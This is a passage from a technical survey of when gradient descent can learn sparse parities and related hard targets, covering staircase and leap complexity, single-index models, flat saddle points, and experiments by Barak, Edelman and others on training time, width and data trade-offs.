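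There is less evidence on the other assumptions. The panel's statement does not cover LPN, LWR or local generators. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (September 2026) gives a new algorithm for a task related to LPN, certifying that no subset fits a set of random labels well, but this algorithm also takes more than polynomial time. None of the attacks of autumn 2026 breaks LPN, unstructured LWE or local generators in polynomial time. If one of these assumptions proved false, the theorems based on it would lose their support, but that alone would not provide a learning algorithm, because the reductions turn learners into attacks and not the reverse.

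### A hard function with no known small network

Gradient descent can also fail on a function that small networks may be unable to compute, such as the Möbius function μ(n). This function is 0 if a square larger than 1 divides the whole number n. Otherwise, it is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, μ(10) = 1, μ(30) = −1 and μ(12) = 0.

Pozdnyakov (2026) proves in *On (Not) Learning the Möbius Function* that noisy gradient descent on a fully connected network of any depth and width, with Gaussian starting weights, almost certainly fails to learn the Möbius function μ(n). The input is either d digits of n in a fixed prime base or the remainders of n on division by d different primes, with each digit or remainder encoded as a point on a circle. If the number of steps, the limit on gradient size and the inverse of the noise are all polynomial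 in d, the network's chance of doing noticeably better than always outputting 0 shrinks faster than any power of 1/d.

The proof uses Abbe and Boix-Adserà's symmetry argument, which reduces the question to how strongly μ correlates with certain simple functions of the input. For binary digits, these functions are the parities, and number theorists had already shown that μ has almost no correlation with any of them. Pozdnyakov extends this to other prime bases.

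Anyone who knows the secret behind a parity or pseudorandom function can write down a small network that computes it. Nobody knows how to write down such a network for the Möbius function μ(n). The obvious method is to factor n, but no known classical algorithm factors large numbers in polynomial time. Ben Green proved that small circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers have almost no correlation with μ, although networks of threshold units can compute more than such circuits. A network's failure to learn μ may therefore reflect a limit on what small networks can compute, in which case a better training method would not help.

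## Theory of which functions gradient descent learns step by step

Gradient descent can learn some functions that contain a hidden parity, as long as simpler parts of the function reveal the hidden bits a few at a time. Write the bits as +1 and −1, and compare two targets that depend on the same three hidden bits out of n:

- the parity x₁x₂x₃
- the "staircase" x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

A small network can compute both the staircase and the parity. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) prove in *The merged-staircase property* that SGD on a network with one hidden layer can learn the staircase from a number of examples proportional to n, but cannot learn the parity alone from so few.

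### How each bit leads to the next

Consider a hidden unit that outputs σ(w·x), where σ is a smooth function, and suppose the network's output is still close to zero. With squared loss, gradient descent moves the weight wᵢ at a rate proportional to the average of

y·σ′(w·x)·xᵢ,

where y is the label and σ′ is the slope of σ. While the weights are small, σ′(w·x) is close to a + b·(w·x) + c·(w·x)², where a, b and c are constants that depend on σ. Multiplying this out and dropping every product of bits that averages to zero leaves these leading terms:

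| Weight | Growth on the staircase | Growth on the parity alone |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | a | 2c·w₂w₃ |
| w₂ | b·w₁ | 2c·w₁w₃ |
| w₃ | 2c·w₁w₂ | 2c·w₁w₂ |

On the staircase, w₁ grows immediately. Once it is large, w₂ grows too, and then w₃.

When the target is the three-bit parity alone, the weight on each of its bits grows in proportion to the product of the other two weights. If n = 100 and the weights start at about 1/√n = 0.1, that product is 0.01. The sampling noise is about 1 per example, so detecting a signal of 0.01 takes about 10,000 examples. For a parity of k bits, the product has k − 1 factors of 1/√n, so the same estimate gives n^(k−1) examples.

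### The merged-staircase property

Any function of bits can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of parities. A function has the merged-staircase property if the parities in this sum can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new bit. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has the property, because the last term introduces no new bits. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ does not, because x₃x₄ introduces two new bits at once.

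Abbe and colleagues prove that this property is necessary, and almost sufficient, for SGD to reach any desired accuracy from a number of examples proportional to n. Their theorem concerns a fixed function of a fixed number P of hidden bits, with uniformly random inputs and squared loss. The network has one hidden layer of smooth units whose starting weights are symmetric about zero and of size about 1/√n. Every training step uses fresh examples.

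The proof analyzes training in the limit of large n, where the starting weights on the hidden bits are effectively zero. On x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, the weights w₂ and w₃ each grow at a rate proportional to the other, so if both start at zero, they stay there.

The condition is only "almost" sufficient because gradient descent fails to learn some symmetric functions that satisfy it, such as x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄. Swapping x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ leaves this function unchanged, so in the limit every hidden unit keeps equal weights on x₁ and x₂, and equal weights on x₃ and x₄. The network therefore cannot distinguish the target's term x₁x₃ from x₂x₃, which is not in the target. Such exceptions require exact coincidences among the coefficients, which randomly chosen coefficients avoid with probability 1.

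The sufficiency proof is further from ordinary practice than the necessity proof. It assumes that the hidden layer is trained before the output layer, and for general functions it uses an artificial σ, a polynomial of degree 2^(8P), which is about 17 million for three hidden bits. For simple staircases, a much wider range of smooth functions can serve as σ. In an experiment with 100 inputs and 100 hidden units, SGD on both layers learned a four-step staircase with an ordinary S-shaped σ, learning the terms from shortest to longest.

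### Leap complexity

Functions without the property can still be learnable, at a higher price. Leap complexity measures how far a function departs from a staircase. It is the largest number of new bits that any term introduces, under the ordering that makes this number as small as possible. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, conjecture that a fully connected network needs about

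n^max(leap − 1, 1)

SGD steps with one fresh example each, apart from logarithmic factors and exceptional coefficients. For three targets that contain the same six-bit parity, this gives, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Target | Leap | Steps for n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | 100 |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 10¹⁰ |

In this example, including a single intermediate term in the target function reduces the training needed by a factor of a million. A teacher can also supply missing steps as additional training data.

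Gradient descent takes only about log n times longer to learn a target with a leap of 2 than one with a leap of 1. On x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, for example, the weights w₂ and w₃ reinforce each other once w₁ has grown, so they increase exponentially from their small starting values. Targets with leaps of 3 or more take much longer to learn.

Training on a target with several leaps alternates between plateaus and sudden drops in the loss. Abbe and colleagues trained 300 hidden units on 100 input bits with the target

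x₁ + x₁⋯x₅ + x₁⋯x₉ + x₁⋯x₁₄,

whose successive leaps are 1, 4, 4 and 5. The network learned the first term in roughly n steps, the next two in roughly n³ steps each and the last in roughly n⁴. On each plateau the weights are near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

That experiment trained both layers at once with plain SGD. The proof covers a more restricted case, with Gaussian inputs, one hidden layer of smooth units, and targets in which each term contains the one before. The algorithm it analyzes also trains the layers separately and resets weights whenever they leave a permitted range. For inputs of random bits, Abbe and colleagues prove a lower bound of order n^leap for algorithms limited to correlational queries, which matches the number of arithmetic operations in their conjecture. For Gaussian inputs, they prove only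 n^(leap/2). Barzilai and Shamir's lower bound for unmodified SGD, n^(s−1), has the same form as the conjecture.

Leap complexity measures only how hard it is to find the hidden bits, which is enough when their number is fixed. Suppose the target is x₁ + 2x₂ + … + P·x_P plus the parity of a known half of these bits. Its leap is 1, because the single-bit terms reveal every hidden bit and its role. But after finding the bits, the network still has to learn the parity of P/2 of them, which may be hard for large P, as it is for the parity of all the input bits.

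### Staircases that need depth

Targets that involve all the input bits are easier if the long terms are products of shorter ones and the network has enough layers to build them up. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, study such targets. For n = 8, their basic example is a weighted sum of three functions:

- x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈
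- x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈

The first layer learns the pairs, the second multiplies pairs to get products of four, and so on. Each layer tests only combinations of features that earlier layers have found and keeps those that occur in the target. There are exponentially many possible parities, but this procedure checks only polynomially many, and about log₂ n layers are enough.

Ren and colleagues also prove that, for large n, no network with a fixed number of layers, polynomial width, smooth units and moderate weights can approximate these functions well. This is a limit on expressivity, so a better training method would not help these networks. The bound applies to tanh units, for example, but not to ReLUs.

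Their method trains one layer at a time by coordinate descent, which changes selected weights instead of following the whole gradient, and the network's design closely follows the structure of the targets. The theorem therefore shows that a deep network can learn hierarchically, but it doesn't show that ordinary SGD makes it do so.

### Hidden directions in continuous inputs

With Gaussian inputs, the learner must find hidden directions instead of hidden bits. In a single-index model, the label is a function f(z) of one number z = w\*·x, where w\* is an unknown vector of length 1. The Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on replace the parities because any two of them are uncorrelated when z is Gaussian.

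The information exponent p of f is the lowest positive degree of a Hermite polynomial that correlates with f. It is 1 for tanh(z), 2 for z² and 3 for z³ − 3z. As Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, SGD that uses each example only once needs about n^max(p − 1, 1) examples. A random starting direction has a cosine of about 1/√n with w\*, and the signal in the gradient contains p − 1 factors of this cosine, as it does for a parity of p bits.

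Unlike the cost of learning a parity, this cost often falls sharply if the learner transforms the labels. Take y = z³ − 3z. The average of y·z is E[z⁴] − 3E[z²] = 3 − 3 = 0, so the labels have no linear correlation with the hidden direction. But the average of y³·z is

945 − 9·105 + 27·15 − 27·3 = 324.

The average of y³·x is therefore 324·w\*, so a learner that cubes the labels can recover the direction of w\*. Ordinary gradient descent on squared loss misses this signal because its gradient contains the label only to the first power.

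Damian and colleagues define the generative exponent as the lowest information exponent that transforming the labels can achieve. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sets out that it is 2 for even polynomials, which give z and −z the same label, and 1 for all other polynomials. If the generative exponent is k, every efficient SQ algorithm needs about n^max(k/2, 1) examples, and Damian and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves this. They also construct smooth functions with every possible generative exponent. With unlimited computing time, a number of examples proportional to n is always enough.

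### Using the same examples twice

Gradient descent can implicitly transform labels if it uses the same examples twice. The first step on an example (x, y) changes a unit's weights w by a multiple of y·x, which shifts w·x on that example by an amount proportional to y. The second gradient then contains y·σ′(w·x + constant·y), which includes higher powers of y.

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* that two steps on the same batch are enough to find many directions that SGD with fresh examples would take much longer to find. The batch size only has to grow in proportion to n. In their simulations with z³ − 3z, n = 5,000 and batches of 15,000 examples, a single ReLU began to align with the hidden direction when trained twice on the same batch, but not when trained on fresh batches. The theorem refutes a conjecture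 by Abbe and colleagues that reusing examples could reduce the number of examples needed only to about n^(leap/2).

Reuse does not help in this way with parity, because transforming a two-valued label adds no information. For example, cubing +1 and −1 leaves them unchanged.

This method also fails on even functions, because no transformation of their labels correlates linearly with the hidden direction. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (Kovačević, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows that many passes over the data can still help, though only by a logarithmic factor. For the target z², SGD with fresh examples and full-batch training on a correlation loss both need about n·log n examples. Full-batch training needs that many because a few examples with unusually large labels dominate the gradient. If the quadratic is cut off at large values, full-batch training needs only a number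 of examples proportional to n, while SGD still needs about n·log n.

The possible savings are larger for functions with higher generative exponents. In *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) present a gradient-based procedure for networks with one hidden layer. It transforms the labels and perturbs the weights to strengthen the signal. The procedure matches the SQ lower bound for every generative exponent k, up to logarithmic factors. They estimate that plain SGD with fresh batches needs at least n^(k−1) examples when k is above 2. The function z²·exp(−z²) has k = 4, so with n = 1,000 the procedure needs on the order of a million examples, while plain SGD needs on the order of a billion. If the hidden direction involves only q of the n inputs, with q well below √n, an adapted version needs about q^k examples.

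*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) describes functions with generative exponents above 2 as finely tuned, because small changes to the function usually lower the exponent. It names parity-like problems as a notable exception.

Defilippis and colleagues find that noise can also make functions with a generative exponent of 2 hard to learn. They define the noise sensitivity exponent β as the smallest whole number for which f(z)^β correlates with z² − 1. If f is even and the signal-to-noise ratio λ is small, finding the hidden direction takes on the order of n/λ examples with unlimited computation, but about n/λ^β with the best algorithm in a broad class of iterative methods. For z⁴ − 6z² + 3, β is 2, so at λ = 0.01, ignoring constants, it takes 100n examples with unlimited computation and 10,000n with the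 iterative algorithm.

The same exponent appears in multi-index models, where the label depends on several hidden directions. Suppose the target is the sum of p copies of an even function f, each applied to a different direction. When a learner tries to isolate one direction, the others act as noise. Telling the directions apart takes on the order of p·n examples in principle, but on the order of p^β·n for the iterative algorithms. A target can therefore be hard to learn in detail even if each of its parts is easy to learn alone.

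### Learned and fixed features

A method with fixed features computes a preset list of functions of the input and trains only the weights that combine them. Abbe and colleagues prove that every such method needs on the order of n³ examples to learn the three-bit staircase, just as it does for the three-bit parity. Training the hidden layer reduces the number of examples needed for the staircase to order n, because the network can use the features it has already learned to learn the next ones.

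This comparison, like earlier ones, assumes a particular input distribution. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, proves an advantage that holds for every distribution. Each input has m blocks of m² bits, so n = m³. Each block has its own hidden conjunction, a condition such as "bit 1 is on and bit 3 is off". The label is positive if at least one block satisfies its condition.

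The network has a separate group of ReLUs for each block. Training first takes one step on the hidden layer, which moves each weight by 1 in the direction that lowers the loss, or leaves it unchanged if its gradient is exactly zero. During this step, random noise in the units' biases makes each unit respond to a different subset of the training examples. Ordinary SGD then trains the output layer.

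For a rare lucky unit, this selection consists of a few positive examples that satisfy its block's condition. Suppose a three-bit block has the condition "bit 1 on and bit 3 off", and the selected examples are 110 and 100. Neither example has bit 1 off or bit 3 on, so the step leaves the weights on those two bit values unchanged and raises the weights on all the others. Afterwards the unit's total falls by 1 for each of those two values in a new input, so it falls by 2 for 011 and not at all for 110. The unit now counts violations of the hidden condition, and the output layer can combine such units to recognise the condition.

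Lucky units are so rare that the network has to be very large. Training time is at most exp(O(m^(2/3)·log²(m/ε))), where ε is the error rate. Representing all the targets with a fixed list of features requires at least 2^(cm) features, for some constant c > 0. This number is larger than any fixed power of the training time, which settles a question Feldman and colleagues posed earlier in 2026. Patel had already found an SQ algorithm with a similar running time for the same targets, but it did not train a neural network.

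A single gradient step can therefore find features that no preset list of comparable size could provide. But the training time grows faster than any polynomial in n, and the network's layout already encodes which bits belong to which block. The result does not extend to parity, where a few positive examples do not rule out individual bits in this way.

### Flat saddle points around parity

On hard targets, training could stall at a bad local minimum, a point where every small change raises the loss, or in a region that is almost flat. Furman and colleagues separate these possibilities in tree tensor networks. Each node holds a table of trainable numbers and multiplies and adds to combine the outputs of the nodes below it. Its output is linear in each input separately, but not in all of them together. With bits encoded as (1, 0) or (0, 1), a tree of XOR nodes computes parity, so the SQ bounds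 for parities apply to these networks too.

Yet Furman and colleagues prove that every minimum-norm local minimum is a global minimum with zero loss. "Minimum-norm" means that no other setting of the weights computes the same function with a smaller sum of squares. If training starts with minimum-norm weights, continuous gradient descent keeps them minimum-norm. Even when the weights are not minimum-norm, some path leads from any setting with nonzero loss to a lower loss without the loss ever increasing. These results assume squared loss over the whole input distribution and a target that the network can compute exactly. Under those assumptions, bad local minima cannot explain why parity is hard to learn.

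What remains is saddle points, and parity has a very flat one. Set every entry of every table to ½, so that the network's output is (½, ½) for all inputs, giving even and odd equal weight. The bottom layer has n/2 nodes, each of which reads two bits. If any one of them still ignores its bits, the output cannot correlate with the full parity. The root, which produces the answer, also has to change. The correlation is therefore a product of at least n/2 + 1 small changes. Furman and colleagues prove that within a distance r of this point, the loss can fall by at most a constant times

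r^(n/2 + 1).

At an ordinary saddle, a move of 0.1 can lower the loss by on the order of 0.1² = 0.01. For a 32-bit parity, the same move can lower it by only about 0.1¹⁷ = 10⁻¹⁷, ignoring the constant. A downhill path exists, but the slope near the saddle is too small to help gradient descent much.

More generally, at any point with zero gradient that is not a global minimum, some node does not use its full capacity, so a smaller network could compute the same function. Furman and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to verify this theorem and the one about local minima. They do not prove that training from a typical start approaches the flat saddle around parity, or calculate how long it would stay there.

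The guarantee about local minima does not extend to ordinary networks. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* analyses two ReLUs trained to imitate two others on Gaussian inputs. If the target units have output weights of opposite sign, both trained units can settle on the same target unit and leave the other unmatched. This is a local minimum with positive loss, even though other weights would give zero loss. The paper finds no such minima when the signs agree.

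Ordinary networks have a closer counterpart to flat saddles. When the weights are near zero, a hidden unit's correlation with a k-bit parity is roughly proportional to the product of its k weights on those bits, so the saddle becomes flatter as k grows. This flatness causes the long plateaus in the leap experiments, and Abbe and colleagues prove that such plateaus occur in their restricted Gaussian setting. Furman and colleagues conjecture that a similar mechanism makes other targets hard to learn, but nobody has proved this for ordinary networks.

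## Experiments that train networks on sparse parities

Ordinary SGD does learn sparse parities when n and k are small. Barak and colleagues trained about 100 million networks, most of them tiny, to see how widely this holds and how fast training time grows. In their main experiments, each training step used fresh random examples.

They tested fifteen standard configurations:

| Architecture | Versions |
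|---|---|
| One hidden layer of ReLUs | 10, 100 or 1,000 units |
| One hidden layer of units that output zᵏ | 10, 100 or 1,000 units |
| A single unit whose output rises and falls repeatedly as z grows, so that it can compute parity alone | Eight variants, including sine waves and zigzags |
| A "PolyNet", which multiplies k weighted sums of the inputs | One |

The experiments combined each configuration with inputs of n = 10, 20 and 30 bits, parities of k = 2, 3 and 4 of those bits, eleven batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three loss functions and three distributions of starting weights. For every combination, at least one of four learning rates gave perfect test accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. Larger batches made success much more reliable.

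Two other designs needed batches of at least 16. One was a network whose hidden layer had only k units, the minimum for computing the parity. The other was a small transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The transformer also needed Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight.

These successes don't contradict the failures that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues saw at around 30 input bits. Their hidden subsets were random, and a random subset of 30 bits usually contains about 15 of them, far more than 4.

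### How training time grows

For a closer look at training time, Barak and colleagues took n from 10 to 40 and k from 2 to 8, with 1,000 runs for each point. At small n, the median number of steps grew roughly as

n^(αk),

where α is a small constant that depends on the architecture. The networks therefore do much better than a blind search through all 2ⁿ subsets, although nothing in their design or starting weights favours functions of few bits. With 30 inputs there are about a billion subsets but only 4,060 of size 3.

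These results are consistent with the statistical query (SQ) bound, which grows as nᵏ for fixed k. Training time in the experiments grows as roughly n^(αk), where α is a constant, so each additional hidden bit multiplies training time by about n^α.

At larger n, the growth became steeper than the formula predicts. Barak and colleagues suspect that the weights move away from their starting values, where the gradient is informative, before training has used enough examples to identify the hidden bits.

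A network with 100 ReLUs learned the parity of 3 bits out of 50 even when 49% of the training labels were flipped, though it took much longer than without the flipped labels. The networks therefore do not carry out Gaussian elimination, which breaks down when labels are noisy.

### Evidence against random search

The loss typically stays flat for most of training and then drops suddenly. Barak and colleagues found evidence that SGD does not reach the answer by random search, although a random search would also produce this pattern. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, so some runs would finish almost at once, but they saw no such early successes in a million runs.

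The time to success depended mostly on the starting weights. Runs that began from the same weights but drew different examples finished at similar times. Wider networks did not finish in proportionally less time, as they would have if each hidden unit searched independently. For parities of 3 bits out of 30, 40 and 50, training time levelled off long before the largest width tested, three million hidden units.

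### The Fourier gap in a single unit

The gradient contains a faint signal about the hidden bits from the very first step. Take one ReLU with five inputs, all its weights equal to 1, and the hidden bits 1 and 2, so that the parity is p(x) = x₁x₂. Under the correlation loss, −E[f(x)·p(x)], one step of gradient descent changes each weight wᵢ by η times

E[p(x)·xᵢ·on(x)],

where on(x) is 1 if x₁ + … + x₅ is positive and 0 otherwise.

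The product p(x)·x₁ is x₂ for the hidden bit x₁, because x₁² = 1, and the product for the irrelevant bit x₃ is x₁x₂x₃. The average is 3/16 for each hidden bit and −1/16 for each of the others. With η = 1, the weights on the two hidden bits rise to about 1.19 and the other three fall to about 0.94. A single unit cannot compute the parity, but its two larger weights now identify the bits in it.

In general, multiplying the parity by a hidden bit gives a parity of k − 1 bits, while multiplying it by any other bit gives a parity of k + 1 bits. The unit's on/off state is a majority vote, and its correlation with the shorter parity is (n − k)/(k − 1) times as strong as with the longer one. The difference between the two correlations is called the Fourier gap, because a function's correlations with parities are its Fourier coefficients.

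The gap shrinks quickly as k grows. For n = 51, the exact formula gives:

| k | Size of slope for a hidden bit | Size of slope for another bit | Examples at which sampling error equals the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | 170 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.000073 | 430,000 |
| 6 | 0.000073 | 0.0000081 | 120 million |

Identifying all the hidden bits reliably takes several times the number in the last column. When k is odd, both slopes are zero because a majority vote has no correlation with parities of an even number of bits, so the units need nonzero constants to break the symmetry.

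Barak and colleagues prove that the gap is at least 0.03·(n − 1)^(−(k−1)/2), so on the order of n^(k−1) examples, up to a logarithmic factor, are enough to identify the hidden bits. Singh and colleagues reach the same threshold for a smooth unit connected to all the inputs.

Barak and colleagues use the gap to derive a full learning guarantee for networks with on the order of k·2ᵏ ReLUs, for even k and starting weights of +1 and −1. The guarantee requires batches of about nᵏ examples, which is large enough for the first step to reveal the hidden bits. No comparable theorem covers their successful runs with one example per step or with Gaussian weights. For Gaussian weights, they computed the gaps exactly at n = 15 using all 32,768 inputs, and a fair share were about as large as the majority vote's.

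In a deeper network, the signal may reach the first layer only through the layers above it. For example, in a network with two hidden layers of squaring units, the first layer computes polynomials of degree 2, which have no correlation with a 4-bit parity, so training that layer alone fails. But when Barak and colleagues trained all the layers together on up to 30 inputs, every run learned the 4-bit parity within 20,000 steps.

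### Progress during the plateau

With small batches, the signal has to build up over many steps before it overtakes the sampling noise. In plots of single units, the weights on the hidden bits grow throughout the plateau, but the loss falls visibly only once they exceed all the other weights.

Barak and colleagues also tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This maximum rises during the plateau in a way that clearly differs from a pure random walk, even while loss and accuracy look the same as they would on random labels.

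The drop is sudden because the weights on the hidden bits reinforce one another. A simplified PolyNet makes this easy to calculate. Suppose 400 input bits fall into four blocks of 100, with one hidden bit in each, and the network multiplies together one weighted sum per block. All weights start at 1. Under exact gradient descent in very small steps on the correlation loss, the irrelevant weights stay at 1, and the weight v on each hidden bit grows at the rate v³, the product of the other three hidden weights. The solution is

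v = 1/√(1 − 2t).

At t = 0.48, v is only 5. The 99 irrelevant bits in each block still outweigh it, and the network is wrong on 49% of inputs. By t = 0.50, v has passed 99 and the network makes no errors. Reducing the error from 50% to 49% takes about 96% of the training time. Barak and colleagues prove that this share approaches 100% as the blocks grow, for any k of at least 3.

However, the error fell steadily from the start, without a plateau, when a network of 1,000 units with activation function zᵏ was trained with large batches. ReLU networks plateaued at every batch size, and this difference remains unexplained.

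### Sign SGD and the lower bound

The guarantee for ReLU networks uses about n^(k+1) examples in total, n² times as many as the Fourier gap suggests are needed. In *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) remove the extra factor of n² with sign SGD, which moves each weight up or down by a fixed amount according to the sign of its gradient. Their version treats gradients below a threshold as zero.

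Their network has one hidden layer of units that output zᵏ, with hidden weights that start at +1 or −1 and output weights fixed at +1 or −1. The theorem asks for:

- a width of at least a constant times 5ᵏ, regardless of n
- batches of about n^(k−1) examples, up to factors that depend on k and log n
- a number of steps proportional to k·log n

Training works by shrinking the irrelevant weights toward zero. At each step, weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − η. In about half of the units, the output weight equals the product of the signs of the k weights on the hidden bits. In these units, the gradient adds back exactly what decay removes from those k weights, so they stay at +1 or −1. The other weights in these units decay, as do all the weights in the remaining units. With η = 0.1, 50 steps reduce the irrelevant weights to about 0.5% of their starting size.

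What survives is a network that computes parity. For k = 2 it is proportional to

(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² − (−x₁ + x₂)² + (−x₁ − x₂)² = 8x₁x₂.

The SQ bound requires the number of queries divided by the squared tolerance to be at least about nᵏ. Each hidden unit has n weights, and the width and the number of steps contribute only factors of k and log n, so sign SGD makes about n queries. Batches of n^(k−1) examples correspond to a tolerance of n^(−(k−1)/2). The ratio is therefore about n × n^(k−1) = nᵏ, which matches the bound up to logarithms for fixed k.

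*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites this theorem as showing that the conjectured complexity of n^(k−1) for learning a parity is tight. The total number of examples matches, but the conjecture is about many small steps with one example each, while sign SGD takes a few steps with very large batches.

The procedure is also tailored to parity. The designer has to know k to choose the activation function, and Kou and colleagues warn that sign SGD may work less well when the relevant features do not line up with individual inputs. They tested it only on small problems, where accuracy over ten runs each averaged 99.7% for parities of 2 out of 8 bits, 97.8% for 3 out of 16 and 96.9% for 4 out of 20.

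### Trading data, width and luck

Fresh examples at every step are a luxury. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, study training on a fixed sample and ask what can make up for scarce data. They write the SQ bound as a trade-off between four resources. Ignoring logarithms, the product

number of weights × number of steps × number of examples

must be at least half the number of possible subsets times the probability of success. A procedure that needs to succeed only once in a hundred runs can thus make do with a hundredth of the resources.

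The experiments also show that widening a network can reduce the data it needs. As in the construction by Singh and colleagues, each hidden unit starts with weights of 1 on s randomly chosen inputs and 0 on the rest. With n = 100 inputs, k = 4 bits in the parity and s = 25, about one unit in 300 is connected to all four bits, so a wide network contains many such units. Each needs roughly 64 times fewer examples than a unit connected to every input.

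When k is even and s is well above k, the theorem requires a width of about (n/s)ᵏ and about n²·(s/k)^(k−1) examples. For k = 4, cutting s to a third of its value multiplies the width by 81 and divides the number of examples by 27.

Units can also start with s inputs, where s is less than k. With n = 100, k = 4 and s = 2, about one unit in 800 starts connected to two of the hidden bits, which leaves only two for training to find. Ignoring constants, 625 units and 25 examples are then enough for one gradient step to create a small subnetwork that approximately computes the parity. Edelman and colleagues do not prove that further training would isolate this subnetwork from the rest of the network.

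About 200,000 training runs tested these trade-offs on parities of k = 3 or 4 bits, with inputs of n = 50 to 300 bits. The networks had between 10 and 100,000 ReLUs, and the training sets had 100 to 1,000,000 examples. Each setting had 50 runs of 100,000 steps, and a run counted as successful if test error fell to 10% or less.

Greater width raised the success rate in almost every setting, in some cases from 0% to 100% with the same training set. For n = 100 and k = 4, one setting succeeded in 98% of runs with 2,000 examples, although there are 3.9 million possible subsets of four inputs. Starting each unit with two nonzero weights helped further, especially at larger n, where the usual starting weights no longer worked. When data were barely sufficient, networks often fitted the training set first and learned the parity much later, a delay known as grokking.

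In some settings, the success rate rose as the training set grew, then fell, and recovered only with much larger sets. Edelman and colleagues do not explain the drop, but the amount of weight decay affected where it occurred. In *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025), networks trained on sparse parities switch from high to low error as the sample grows, and moderate noise in training lowers the sample size needed for this switch.

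Edelman and colleagues tested whether networks learn parities because a few units happen to start with favorable weights. They trained a network of 100 units on the parity of 5 out of 50 input bits and kept the five units with the largest final weights. They then reset these five to their starting weights and trained them alone. This small network learned quickly, while most networks of the same size with new random weights did not.

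The method carried over only partly to ordinary data. On 16 standard classification tasks with tabular data, such as credit records and physics measurements, wide networks with sparse starting weights usually did better than other networks. In some cases they also beat random forests, which combine many decision trees. When predicting forest cover, the networks had an error of 6.3%, compared with 19.1% for random forests. But when only 1% of the data was available, random forests still did better on most tasks.

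### Many plateaus that add up to a smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses parities to show that the average loss of large models can fall smoothly with size and data even when single skills appear suddenly. Its multitask sparse parity data set contains 500 separate 3-bit parities of the same 100 bits, with additional input bits that indicate which parity to compute. The i-th task appears in proportion to 1/i^1.4, so the first task is about 25 times as common as the tenth and 630 times as common as the hundredth.

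On each task the loss stays flat and then drops, roughly in order of frequency. The average over all tasks falls smoothly because the drops happen at different times. If a network has learned the n most common tasks, its remaining loss is the total frequency of the others, which is roughly proportional to n^(−0.4). Michaud and colleagues assume that each task takes up the same number of weights and that learning it requires a fixed number of relevant examples. This predicts

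loss ∝ (number of weights)^(−0.4) and loss ∝ (number of examples)^(−0.29).

Ten times as many weights should then reduce the loss by 60%, and ten times as many examples should reduce it by 48%. Networks with 10 to 500 hidden units roughly matched these predictions, though the results for width were noisier.

Later work supports the separate drops in loss on each task more firmly than it supports the exponents. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained networks on 64 two-bit parities and found that the average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical task. The networks usually learned more frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time.

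*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the exponents on Michaud and colleagues' task depend on the settings of the Adam optimiser. At the best settings, they tend to fall between the predictions of two models. In the original model, the time to learn a task is inversely proportional to its frequency, which gives an exponent of 0.29 for the number of steps. In a "domino" model, the network learns tasks one after another, each in about the same time, which gives 0.4. A power law in the average loss therefore does not show how training moves from one task to the next.

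Minniti and colleagues also built tasks from two parities, one private to the task and one shared with other tasks. The answer is 0 if both parities are 1, and 1 otherwise. In the example they highlight, the network learned the private parity first, and the loss plateaued near half a bit. A network that has learned only the private parity should have about this loss, because the answer is always 1 when that parity is 0, and equally likely to be 0 or 1 when that parity is 1. The loss fell again when the network learned the shared parity.

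The pattern is less clear in natural language. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of language models of different sizes on individual words and word fragments. For a few of these, the loss dropped sharply once, but for most it fell at several model sizes, which may mean that predicting them draws on many skills.

All 500 tasks in the parity experiment are 3-bit parities, so the network can learn each one once it appears often enough. Adding a rare 20-bit parity would barely change the average curve, whether or not the network learned it, so a smooth curve doesn't show whether the network learned a given task.

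### What small experiments can show about growth

Experiments have stayed within a narrow range of sizes, partly because larger ones soon become too expensive. Recent work uses similar problems:

| Source | n and k | Possible subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Barak and colleagues, largest case in the main tests | 30, 4 | 27,405 |
| Edelman and colleagues, largest case | 300, 4 | 331 million |
| *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) | 400, 2; 100, 3; 50, 4 | 79,800; 161,700; 230,300 |
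| *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) | 40, 3 | 9,880 |
| *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) | 50, 5 | 2.1 million |

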